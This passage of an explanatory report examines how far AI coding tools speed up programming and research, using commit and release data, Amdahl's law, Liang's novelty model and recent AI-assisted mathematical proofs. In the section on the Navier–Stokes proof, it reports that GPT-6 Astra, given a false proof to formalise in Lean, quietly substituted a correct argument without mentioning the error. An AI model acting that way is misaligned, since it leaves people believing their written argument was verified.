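| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Commits rose by about 180%, much more than releases did. Wordier code could explain some of the rise in lines, but not this gap. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. They fitted a simple model of these stages to the autocomplete figures and estimated an elasticity of substitution between code and human effort of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are useful only in a fixed ratio, and a high one would mean that extra code could easily make up for missing human effort. At 0.25, extra code achieves little unless people also do more of the later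 work.

The totals should be read with some care because they add up estimates from partly different groups of programmers. The figures for releases cover only people who had released something in the weeks before they adopted AI. They also leave out agents that work alone, since these cannot publish a release themselves. The results vary greatly by tool. Releases rose by 29% for users of Claude Code and hardly at all for users of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents.

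New apps have nevertheless become more common. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. On Google's app store, a long decline ended and a modest recovery began.

But people don't seem to use more new software. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads or user ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals did not rise in any of the stores. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be worse, or they may be competing for the same limited attention. The data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

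Downloads are a poor measure of the value of research software. The microbiologist's program has one user and still saves her almost three weeks. For research, Demirer and colleagues' figures on releases are therefore more informative than their figures on downloads, although a scientist can finish a useful analysis without releasing anything. The researchers also have no data on software that companies write for internal use.

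### Programming by scientists

Neither METR's trials nor the records that He and Demirer used show how long scientists take to write programs for their own research. The preterm-birth study timed the chatbots but did not have scientists write the same programs by hand for comparison. Anyone estimating the gain for scientists has to extrapolate from professional programmers.

Scientists may see a larger gain. They often write small new programs, and He and colleagues found the biggest effects in newer projects. METR's programmers lost the most time on the tasks they knew best, while a scientist may be working with tools she barely knows. In Demirer and colleagues' data, agents that work alongside a programmer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of programmers and by 62% among the most active. However, the least active quarter had averaged only 0.4 commits a week, so the 217%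 increase amounted to less than one extra commit a week.

On the other hand, professional programmers can often see when code is wrong, and many work on projects with thorough tests. A scientist who programs rarely may accept code that a professional would reject. She would then record a large speed-up on the task but lose time later, when a colleague cannot reproduce her results.

### Whether the evidence is out of date

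Enthusiasts object that trials always lag behind the models. METR's first trial tested AI from early 2025, and its second had problems partly because programmers had come to value AI so highly. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code's effect on early users' commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They attribute the rise to the better model rather than users' growing experience, because users of autocomplete, whose model did not change, saw no similar rise.

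He and his colleagues are less sure that anyone can separate the effect of new models from the effect of programmers' experience with AI. In their data, programmers were using AI more and more as each new model came out. When they tested a month with no new model, they found a jump as large as those after releases. If experience matters as much as they suspect, short trials will underestimate how much AI speeds up programming, even with the latest models.

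The objection is a good reason not to use the 19% slowdown as an estimate for today, but it is weaker against the gap between code and finished software. That gap persists in app-store figures and records of overloaded reviewers that run into 2026. It also did not narrow between earlier generations of tools. Releases rose by a little over a quarter as much as commits did with autocomplete, and by about a fifth as much with agents that work alongside the programmer.

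These records end by about mid-2026, so they leave out the newest models. Releases also lag behind new code, so some of the gain may not have appeared yet. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as AI takes over more of the later stages. Agents already increased the number of pull requests far more than the autocomplete-based model predicted, which suggests they help with more than writing code.

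Companies can also reorganise. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer attributes many of the delays to ways of working that are older than AI, and suggests smaller teams and more people on the later stages. The company that He and colleagues studied went further and let AI approve some changes without human review. A research group could do the same, but it would then need another way to make sure its programs give correct results.

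## How much a project gains when only its programming gets faster

The microbiologist with the bacterial plates cut her programming from 120 hours to 10. If a better coding agent cut the original 120 hours to 4, the task speed-up would be 30. How much sooner she would finish the project depends on how much of it was originally programming.

### Amdahl's law

Let T be the time the project used to take, p the share of that time that went into programming, and s the task speed-up. Programming used to take pT and now takes pT/s, while everything else still takes (1 − p)T. The project speed-up is the old total divided by the new one, and T cancels out:

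project speed-up = T / ((1 − p)T + pT/s) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers that divide their work among many processors.

If the 120 hours of programming are 30% of the project, the other work takes 280 hours. The project shrinks from 400 hours to 284 and finishes 1.4 times as fast. If the same 120 hours are 90% of the project, the other work takes about 13 hours. The project shrinks from 133 hours to about 17 and finishes 7.7 times as fast.

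| Share of time spent programming (p) | Project speed-up if s = 3 | Project speed-up if s = 30 | Project speed-up if programming takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 16% | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 7.7 | 10 |

The last column is the upper limit, 1/(1 − p). A project that is 30% programming is already close to its limit when s is 30, so further improvements in coding agents would hardly affect it. Going from 10 hours to 4 raises its speed-up only from 1.38 to 1.41. In a project that is 90% programming, the same change raises the speed-up from 5.7 to 7.7.

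Blekhman uses Amdahl's law to argue that AI will do little for biomedical research for now. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project, he writes, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. The arithmetic is right, but the 5% is an illustration, not a measurement, and it doesn't include programming.

### The share of research that is programming

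In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted to know how technical researchers spend their working day. He could find no earlier study, so he recorded his own hours through the spring and summer. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time had gone into "getting into a position to think". Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech in noise. No two measured the noise the same way, so he spent several hours converting the data and then saw the answer in a few seconds.

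If AI could do all of that preparation 30 times as fast, Licklider would have worked 5.6 times as fast. But he studied only himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. Keeping the records soon became the main thing he did, and he had to record less detail than he had planned. The 85% also covers much more than programming, since it includes finding information, calculating and plotting graphs by hand.

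*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a ten-day study in which AI agents wrote multiple-choice questions and a researcher compared them with questions from existing tests. The researcher worked about 80 hours, spending 52.5% of that time building and running the programs that produced the questions and 10% defining the research problem. The researcher already used AI to write code, so programming would probably have taken a larger share of the time without it.

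Larger surveys differ mainly because they ask different people. In older estimates, scientists spend about 30% to 35% of their time developing software. *Requirements Engineering for Research Software* (2024) cites a 2022 international survey of 1,324 people who make research software, around half of whom spent more than 50% of their time developing it. The share varies widely even within one institution. *A Survey on Sustainable Software Ecosystems to Support Experimental and Observational Science* (2022) asked 38 people who develop research software at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States how much of their time that work took. Their answers ranged from under 20% to over 80%, and no 20-point band contained more than 29% of them.

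Surprisingly, professional programmers report lower figures. In *Time Warp* (2025), developers spent about 11% of their week coding, 9% debugging and 12% on meetings and other communication. Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* puts coding at 16%. Atlassian sells software for organising teams, so it has an interest in showing that the problems lie outside coding, but *Knowledge Activation* (2026) also reports 16%, from a separate survey by the research firm IDC.

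These figures are low partly because they count only the writing of code. *Knowledge Activation* also cites a study that observed 78 professionals for 3,148 hours and found that they spent about 58% of their time working out what existing programs do. In Amdahl's law, p and s must use the same definition of programming. The microbiologist would have spent only 48 of her 120 hours writing code, but the thirtyfold speed-up applies to all 120, including planning and checking, so p must include those tasks too.

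The survey in *Knowledge Activation* shows how a large saving in coding time can be a small saving overall. Engineers who used a company's AI tool reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. If they spent 16% of a 40-hour week coding, and all the savings came from that time, the tool cut their coding time by about 40% but made their week's work only 1.07 times as fast.

The most useful figures for laboratory science come from *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), in which Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about one project each, from first idea to publication. The projects took 72 months on average, of which 52 were mental rather than physical work. The three longest stages were running experiments, getting the paper published and analysing data. Most of the programming in such a project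 is for data analysis, so p is well below the 73% that was mental work.

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate what general AI could do for an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 of physical work. Making all the mental work 100 times as fast cuts the project to 12.2 months, a speed-up of about three. An AI system that only writes programs would speed it up less, because the 24 months also include reading, designing experiments, interpreting results and writing papers.

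A p of 0.3 therefore seems reasonable for a scientist who programs regularly. A p of 0.9 fits a specialist, or a project whose data are ready and whose results are quick to check. For a biologist who spends most of a project at the bench, p may be only a few percent.

### Programming off the critical path

Surveys measure shares of working time, which can differ greatly from shares of calendar time when several people work at once.

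A hypothetical team builds an instrument to measure air pollution. A technician needs eight weeks to assemble it, and during that time a programmer spends three weeks writing its control software. The team then measures for four weeks, spends three weeks writing a program to analyse the data, and takes three more to write the paper. That is 21 weeks of work, six of them programming, so p is 0.29. With an s of 30, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.38.

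The whole project becomes only 1.19 times as fast. It used to take 18 calendar weeks, and the control software didn't add to that time because it was ready long before the instrument. With AI, each program takes half a day, and the project takes 15.1 weeks. Amdahl's law gives the same speed-up if p is programming's share of the critical path, which is three weeks out of 18.

A well-organised team might gain nothing, because it could write the analysis program during the four weeks of measurement and test it on made-up data. The project would then take 15 weeks with or without AI. A change in the critical path can also limit the gain. If the control software had taken ten weeks by hand, writing it in an afternoon would save only two weeks, because the team would still have to wait eight weeks for the instrument.

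AI agents that carry out whole studies on a computer also spend much of their time on things other than programming. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three such agents took 4.1 to 13 hours to go from idea to paper, and each spent most of that time on experiments. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) gave agents the job of improving AI systems. Waiting, submitting work and having it graded took 35% to 95% of the elapsed time, depending on the run. Faster programming would not have shortened these waits, although faster computers might have.

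### Trying more versions

Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same size. A researcher who can get a program in four hours may prefer to spend the same three weeks on a bigger project. In those three weeks, or 120 working hours, the microbiologist could try 30 ways of modelling her bacteria's growth instead of one. The computer scientist John Gustafson argued in 1988 that people use parallel computers this way, to solve bigger problems in the same time, and this is now called Gustafson's law.

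Faster programming can let researchers try more approaches. Licklider wrote that what he chose to attempt depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on how much clerical work it involved. If each way of modelling the bacteria independently has a 10% chance of working, one attempt will probably fail, but with 30 attempts the chance that at least one works is 96%. As with the Bun port, a ratio of times doesn't measure this gain.

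However, the researcher has to be able to tell which model works. Suppose none of the 30 models finds a real effect, and she checks each one with a statistical test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 79%. She can guard against this by trying the best model on new plates, but then she has to grow more bacteria.

Faster programming can also slow a project down by overloading its checks. *Between Spark and Silicon* argues that an AI agent can produce more versions of a chip design than engineers and their testing software can examine. The number of candidates then rises while the number of accepted changes falls.

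Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) provides early evidence on what researchers do with the time they save. The company surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, and 20% of them used coding agents regularly. Compared with others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, regular users had started about 10% more empirical projects in six months and posted about 75% more working papers, but they had not submitted more papers to journals.

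Coding agents were new when Anthropic ran its survey, so the extra papers may not have reached journals yet. Or agents may help more with starting a project than with finishing it. The survey can't show that the agents caused any of the difference, because productive researchers may have adopted them first. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, acknowledges this and is running a randomised experiment.

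### Redesigning the project

Researchers can also change the mix of work in a project. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), a paper on computer design, points out that the law assumes a fixed division between the part that speeds up and the part that doesn't. But a scientist who can now program in almost no time might replace a new experiment with a thorough analysis of public data.

Suppose an engineer who designs propellers spends 30% of her time programming simulations and 70% building and testing prototypes, and AI makes her 30 times as fast at the programming. How much she gains depends on the elasticity of substitution between programming and experiments, which is how easily one can replace the other.

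If every design needs a fixed number of simulations and a fixed number of prototypes, the elasticity is zero. Extra simulations don't help her, and she finishes 1.41 times as many designs as before, as Amdahl's law predicts. If simulations can replace many of the prototypes, the elasticity is higher, and she gains more by moving some of her time into programming. The second of METR's two equations for converting code output into productivity covers both cases and reduces to Amdahl's law when the elasticity is zero.

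| Elasticity of substitution | Her output compared with before | Share of her time spent programming afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 times | 1% |
| 0.25 | 1.54 times | 3% |
| 1 | 2.77 times | 30% |
| 2 | 9.7 times | 93% |

With hard substitution she gains about half as much again, and with easy substitution nearly ten times as much. The programming is equally fast in every row, but to get the gain in the last row she has to give up almost all her prototypes, which makes sense only if she can trust the simulations. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 was for professional programmers. Nobody seems to have estimated the figure for programming and experiments in science, where it must vary a great deal by field.

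Computers now do in moments almost all the calculation that Licklider described as taking hours, which is far more than a 30-fold speed-up. Yet data analysis was still among the longest stages in the projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues studied. Biologists responded to faster calculation partly by collecting far more data, and analysing those data takes months again. This makes p a poor guide to the distant future, since a share that AI shrinks today may grow back as researchers become more ambitious.

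### The novelty bottleneck

Even in a project done entirely on a computer, somebody has to decide what to do. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) argues that this limits the gain from AI, just as the part of a project that doesn't get faster limits the overall speedup in Amdahl's law.

Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction of them, ν (the Greek letter nu), are novel, which means that the AI agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to make those decisions herself. She also has to divide up the task, check the agent's output and correct its mistakes, and Liang assumes that the work of each grows in proportion to the size of the task. Her total effort is then

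H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's are the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the task. A better agent lowers the numbers in the brackets. But as long as their sum is above zero, a task twice as large needs twice as much human effort.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel. A person working without AI would put in one unit of effort per decision. She needs 0.84 units with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a much more capable one. Novel decisions account for 0.30 of that 0.36, so even a flawless agent could save her little more.

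In Liang's model of teams, people have to combine their own output with what their colleagues' agents produce, so the best team size shrinks as agents improve. In one example, agents that cut the work per decision to a tenth reduce the best team size from 100 people to about 18. Total human labour falls about tenfold, but the project finishes only 1.8 times as fast. These figures depend on the coordination costs Liang chose for the example.

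These simulations confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but they aren't evidence about real projects. Liang describes the main result as little more than bookkeeping. The paper also compares the model with real studies, including METR's first trial, and attributes the slowdown there to the tasks being highly novel to the AI. But nobody measured how novel they were, and any disappointing result could be explained this way after the fact. A proper test would measure novelty first and then predict the speed-up.

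The argument depends most on the assumption that AI can't take over the novel decisions, which Liang defines by what the person wants. Some of these decisions do belong to the person, such as whether the microbiologist should count two bursts of growth as one period or two. But Liang later applies the same limit to scientific insights, such as the idea for a new theory or type of AI system. An insight is different from a preference. An AI system doesn't need to predict what a mathematician wants in order to find a proof she hadn't thought of, and a computer can often check the proof.

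AI systems have also begun to do some of this work. Blekhman describes two that generate hypotheses and analyse data, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, and says they did in hours what would typically take a team weeks or months. Robin identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. A candidate is still far from a treatment, and people judged which results mattered, but Robin produced a hypothesis, which is part of the work Liang expects to remain human.

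Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight researchers to imagine extremely capable AI that everyone involved in research could use. Seven thought that even then, a hundredfold speed-up of hypothesis generation was an overestimate. The sample is small, though, and someone who rejects a factor of 100 may still expect a factor of ten.

Liang accepts that the novel share can shrink, and calls this perhaps the paper's most important concession. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes such a change in its model of AI research, where the share of tasks that only humans can do falls by a fixed percentage for each 1% rise in the level of technology. If people must do 10% of the work, a project can run at most ten times as fast, and if that share falls to 5%, the limit doubles to 20. But the model assumes that the share falls and doesn't measure how quickly.

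The share of decisions that the person has to make could even fall during a single project. Liang assumes that an agent's knowledge of what the person wants stays fixed while it works, and says the argument is most likely to fail if the agent learns on the job. Suppose a task has 1,000 decisions. If 30% of decisions are always novel, the person makes 300, and doubling the task adds another 300. If the agent learns so quickly that the chance of a novel decision falls to one in ten by the tenth decision and one in 1,000 by the thousandth, the person makes only seven or eight, and doubling the task adds less than one on average. Liang says that no current system learns like this, although an agent that keeps notes on a researcher's earlier answers can already avoid asking the same question twice.

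Liang also thinks that insights have to come one after another, because each builds on the last, so a million AI researchers could not have them all at once. That may be right, but it limits AI less than it limits people. As Liang acknowledges, an AI system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could go through a year's worth of insights in a few days.

If AI does take over some of the judgment, the gain could be larger than the share of time spent on judgment suggests. One of the eight biomedical researchers recalled a project that spent 12 months on experiments to optimise the wrong thing. Faster programming would not have prevented this, and the researcher doubted that AI with human-level judgment would have either. But an adviser, human or AI, who noticed the mistake after one month would have saved 11 months. Projects in that survey averaged 72 months, and saving 11 of those makes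 a project 1.18 times as fast. Making programming 30 times as fast gives the same gain when programming is 16% of the work.

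## Research that can be done entirely on computers

Mathematicians and most AI researchers don't need to grow bacteria or assemble instruments. An AI system can propose an idea, work it out and sometimes check it without waiting for anything outside the computer. Nearly every step can get faster, so by Amdahl's law the whole project can speed up much more than a laboratory project can. If AI can't greatly speed up these fields, it is unlikely to do so in others.

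Results in these fields differ mainly in how long they take to check. A computer can completely check some mathematical proofs and score a new AI model on a test. Deciding whether experiments answer the question that prompted them still depends largely on human judgment.

### Formal proof and long use

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Its users share Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on.

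On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. Dozens of people compiled the code within a day, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. One independent checking program checked it in about 28 minutes and another in about three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

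People take much longer to check proofs by reading them. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that those mathematicians are still working through it.

The Lean community made sure of four things:

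1. The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib is correct.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Every step follows from the rules of logic.

Computers did almost all the work on the last three. The first needs human judgment, but specialists had written and examined the statement before Alpöge released his proof, so the specification existed in advance, as it did for the Bun port.

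Lean can have faults. In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which describes a bug that made a bogus proof of a few lines appear to have been checked. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. Partly to guard against such bugs, volunteers ran several independent checkers on the Riemann proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

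A computer can also check a proof that a program is correct. De Moura (2026) describes in *Lean* how an AI system translated zlib, a library for compressing files, into Lean and proved that it works for every possible input. Tests cover only the inputs somebody tries, and the million checks on Bun missed at least 19 faults.

Such a proof shows only that the program does what its formal specification requires. If the specification had required the microbiologist's program to discard every well in which nothing grows for six hours, the program would have discarded her slow strain even with a correct proof.

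For other programs, nobody can write down in advance what would count as success. For example, a researcher can prove that a flood-forecasting program solves its equations correctly, but she has to compare its forecasts with real floods to learn whether the equations describe the river. She can start with old records, but if the river has changed since then, she may have to wait several winters for new floods, even if an AI agent wrote the program in an afternoon.

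### From GPT-5 to the October manuscripts

A year before the Riemann proof, AI models contributed much smaller mathematical results. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 helped with research in mathematics, physics, biology and other fields. The 14 authors, half of whom work for OpenAI, report four new mathematical results, which they checked by hand and call modest in scope.

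Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on gradient descent, which looks for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. If the steps are short enough, each one lowers the function by no more than the step before it. The paper proved this for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the slope can change, and showed that this can fail above 1.75/L. GPT-5 Pro took 17 and a half minutes to produce a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L, and Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct.

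Bubeck estimates that some experts could have done this in hours and most would have needed a few days. If an expert would have taken two eight-hour days, the task speed-up is about 55, not counting the time Bubeck spent checking. But the second version of the paper already contained the best possible result, 1.75/L. Bubeck chose the problem because he knew an improvement existed, whereas a researcher with a new question doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

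Alex Lupsasca, a physicist, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, the model wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. He gave it a simpler version of the equation for empty, flat space, which it solved in ten minutes. When he asked the original question again, it found the right answer in 18 minutes.

The three attempts took 34 minutes in total. Lupsasca thinks good prompting could cut the time between an idea and a publishable result from months to days. However, he could tell the first answer was wrong because he had already found the symmetries himself. Someone who had not might have dropped the question after five minutes.

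In a third case, GPT-5 Pro correctly predicted that briefly blocking sugar metabolism in certain immune cells would make them better at killing cancer cells. Only a laboratory experiment could confirm the prediction, and the immunologist who asked the model had already done one.

By August 2026 OpenAI was publishing larger results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. The company put the computing cost at about $2,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

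A company can choose which successes to publish, so an independent test with a fixed budget better shows how often AI succeeds. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered important and difficult from the more than 1,200 that Paul Erdős posed. Each AI model got one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its solution in Lean.

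GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), one in 15 hours and the other in 16. The other four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, solved none. Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved three more problems, and the total cost rose from about $20,000 to more than $220,000.

More attempts helped with some problems but not others. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each, and solved each of two others in one of three attempts. It tried most of the remaining problems two to five times, and none of those 172 attempts succeeded.

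Requiring Lean probably lowered the scores. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of an established theorem that Mathlib lacked. A model can therefore find a solution but run out of money before writing it in Lean.

By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. Many of those solutions came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results.

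OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. If so, the model needed even less than the hours of discussion suggested for programming. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports.

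Independent checking of the manuscripts is incomplete. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI acknowledges that those without them may contain errors. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error in one of them, and it has revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports.

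### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal model had proved that a smooth flow can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

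OpenAI says the agents found the proof 88 hours after the first one started, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. About 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the successful group. If they had all worked for the whole 88 hours, that would be about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

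OpenAI's staff partly steered the agents by giving different groups different versions of the problem, and later by using an AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. The staff had started the project after hearing a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumor turned out to concern work on a related problem by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University.

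Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, the 88 hours leave out some of the human work behind the proof.

The theorem is better verified than the 166-page paper that presents it. Lean has accepted a proof of the theorem, but in September the physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think any person had completely verified the paper (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code and the paper contain different arguments.

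Their simplest example of such a mismatch uses the expression x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. Astra switched to the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the error, and returned a correct proof that Lean accepted even though the written proof was wrong.

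One estimate in the Navier–Stokes paper limits the size of a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The Lean version needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves something weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code uses a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean check can't show that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong.

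They also argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation of any mathematical text is harder than problems that no computer program can solve in general. This result concerns the general problem, so it doesn't rule out checking a particular translation. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

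On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force. Nobody outside their team has checked it yet, according to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that was still unreleased when the newspaper published *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

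### Correct proofs that people don't understand

A proof can be correct without teaching anyone much. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, in a 129-page paper. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had led a human effort to write such a proof since 2024. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled the 13 million lines himself and said that the result tells us nothing about mathematics.

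The Riemann proof is new, but its author, Alpöge, doesn't fully understand it. He chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some in areas of mathematics where he is not an expert. He warned that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense". He now wants to turn the code into something people can read.

OpenAI's October manuscripts can also be hard to understand. Information Age reports that one mathematician found a paper on a favorite problem of his so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. In November, a committee of five physicists was satisfied with OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. They had checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory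 underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

Some of these proofs are useful even if nobody reads them. Many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so the proof of the hypothesis establishes all of their conclusions. Mathematicians had also hoped that a proof would require new methods they could use elsewhere. It is unclear whether this one contains such methods, and finding out will take people, perhaps with help from AI, much longer than the three minutes a proof checker needed to verify it.

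Official recognition takes even longer. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules for the prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

Ordinary mathematicians are starting to use AI too. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged its use, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

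### AI companies' measures of their own research

AI researchers also do most of their work on computers. They change the code that trains a model, run it and measure how good the resulting model is. AI companies have a strong reason to automate this work, since better models could speed up the next round of research.

Anthropic tests how much faster Claude can make a piece of training code run. The company reports that Claude made the code about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures don't measure how much Claude speeds up the research. If Claude took as long as a person to find the improvements, the task speed-up would be 1, however fast the code ran afterwards.

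Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so a model that misjudges what counts as leading could distort the index.

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

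These interventions limit how many agents one person can use. If each task needs 30 minutes of a researcher's attention, she can supervise at most 16 tasks in an eight-hour day, even if the agents finish the rest of each task in seconds.

Anthropic reports, however, that it has found no sustained doubling of the pace of its AI development that it can attribute to AI. This finding is less flattering than the company's other figures, so self-interest is less likely to explain it.

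The findings are compatible. If the 26% of work that Claude leads were a share of working time, and Claude did it instantly, all the work would get done only 1.35 times as fast. To double its pace, the company would also have to do the other 74% about one and a half times as fast. In the earlier example based on METR's equations, a researcher who produced eight times as much code was about 1.7 times as productive overall. A company full of such researchers would be moving much faster than before but would still report that its pace had not doubled.

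### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the two results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

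The agents had thus automated the programming, which is the part of research that the claim is mainly about, but this was not enough to produce an acceptable paper. When an agent makes a mistake in a Lean proof, it gets an error message and can try again. But the results of an unconvincing experiment look much like any others, and no program checks whether the experiment answers the question.

Two projects are a very small sample, and the judges may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. AI companies have also released stronger models since July. The agents worked without the original authors, whereas the claim is about a researcher who discusses the work with the AI system. An author who saw a poor experiment on the first day could have asked for a better one and still left the engineering to the agents.

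### Computing time

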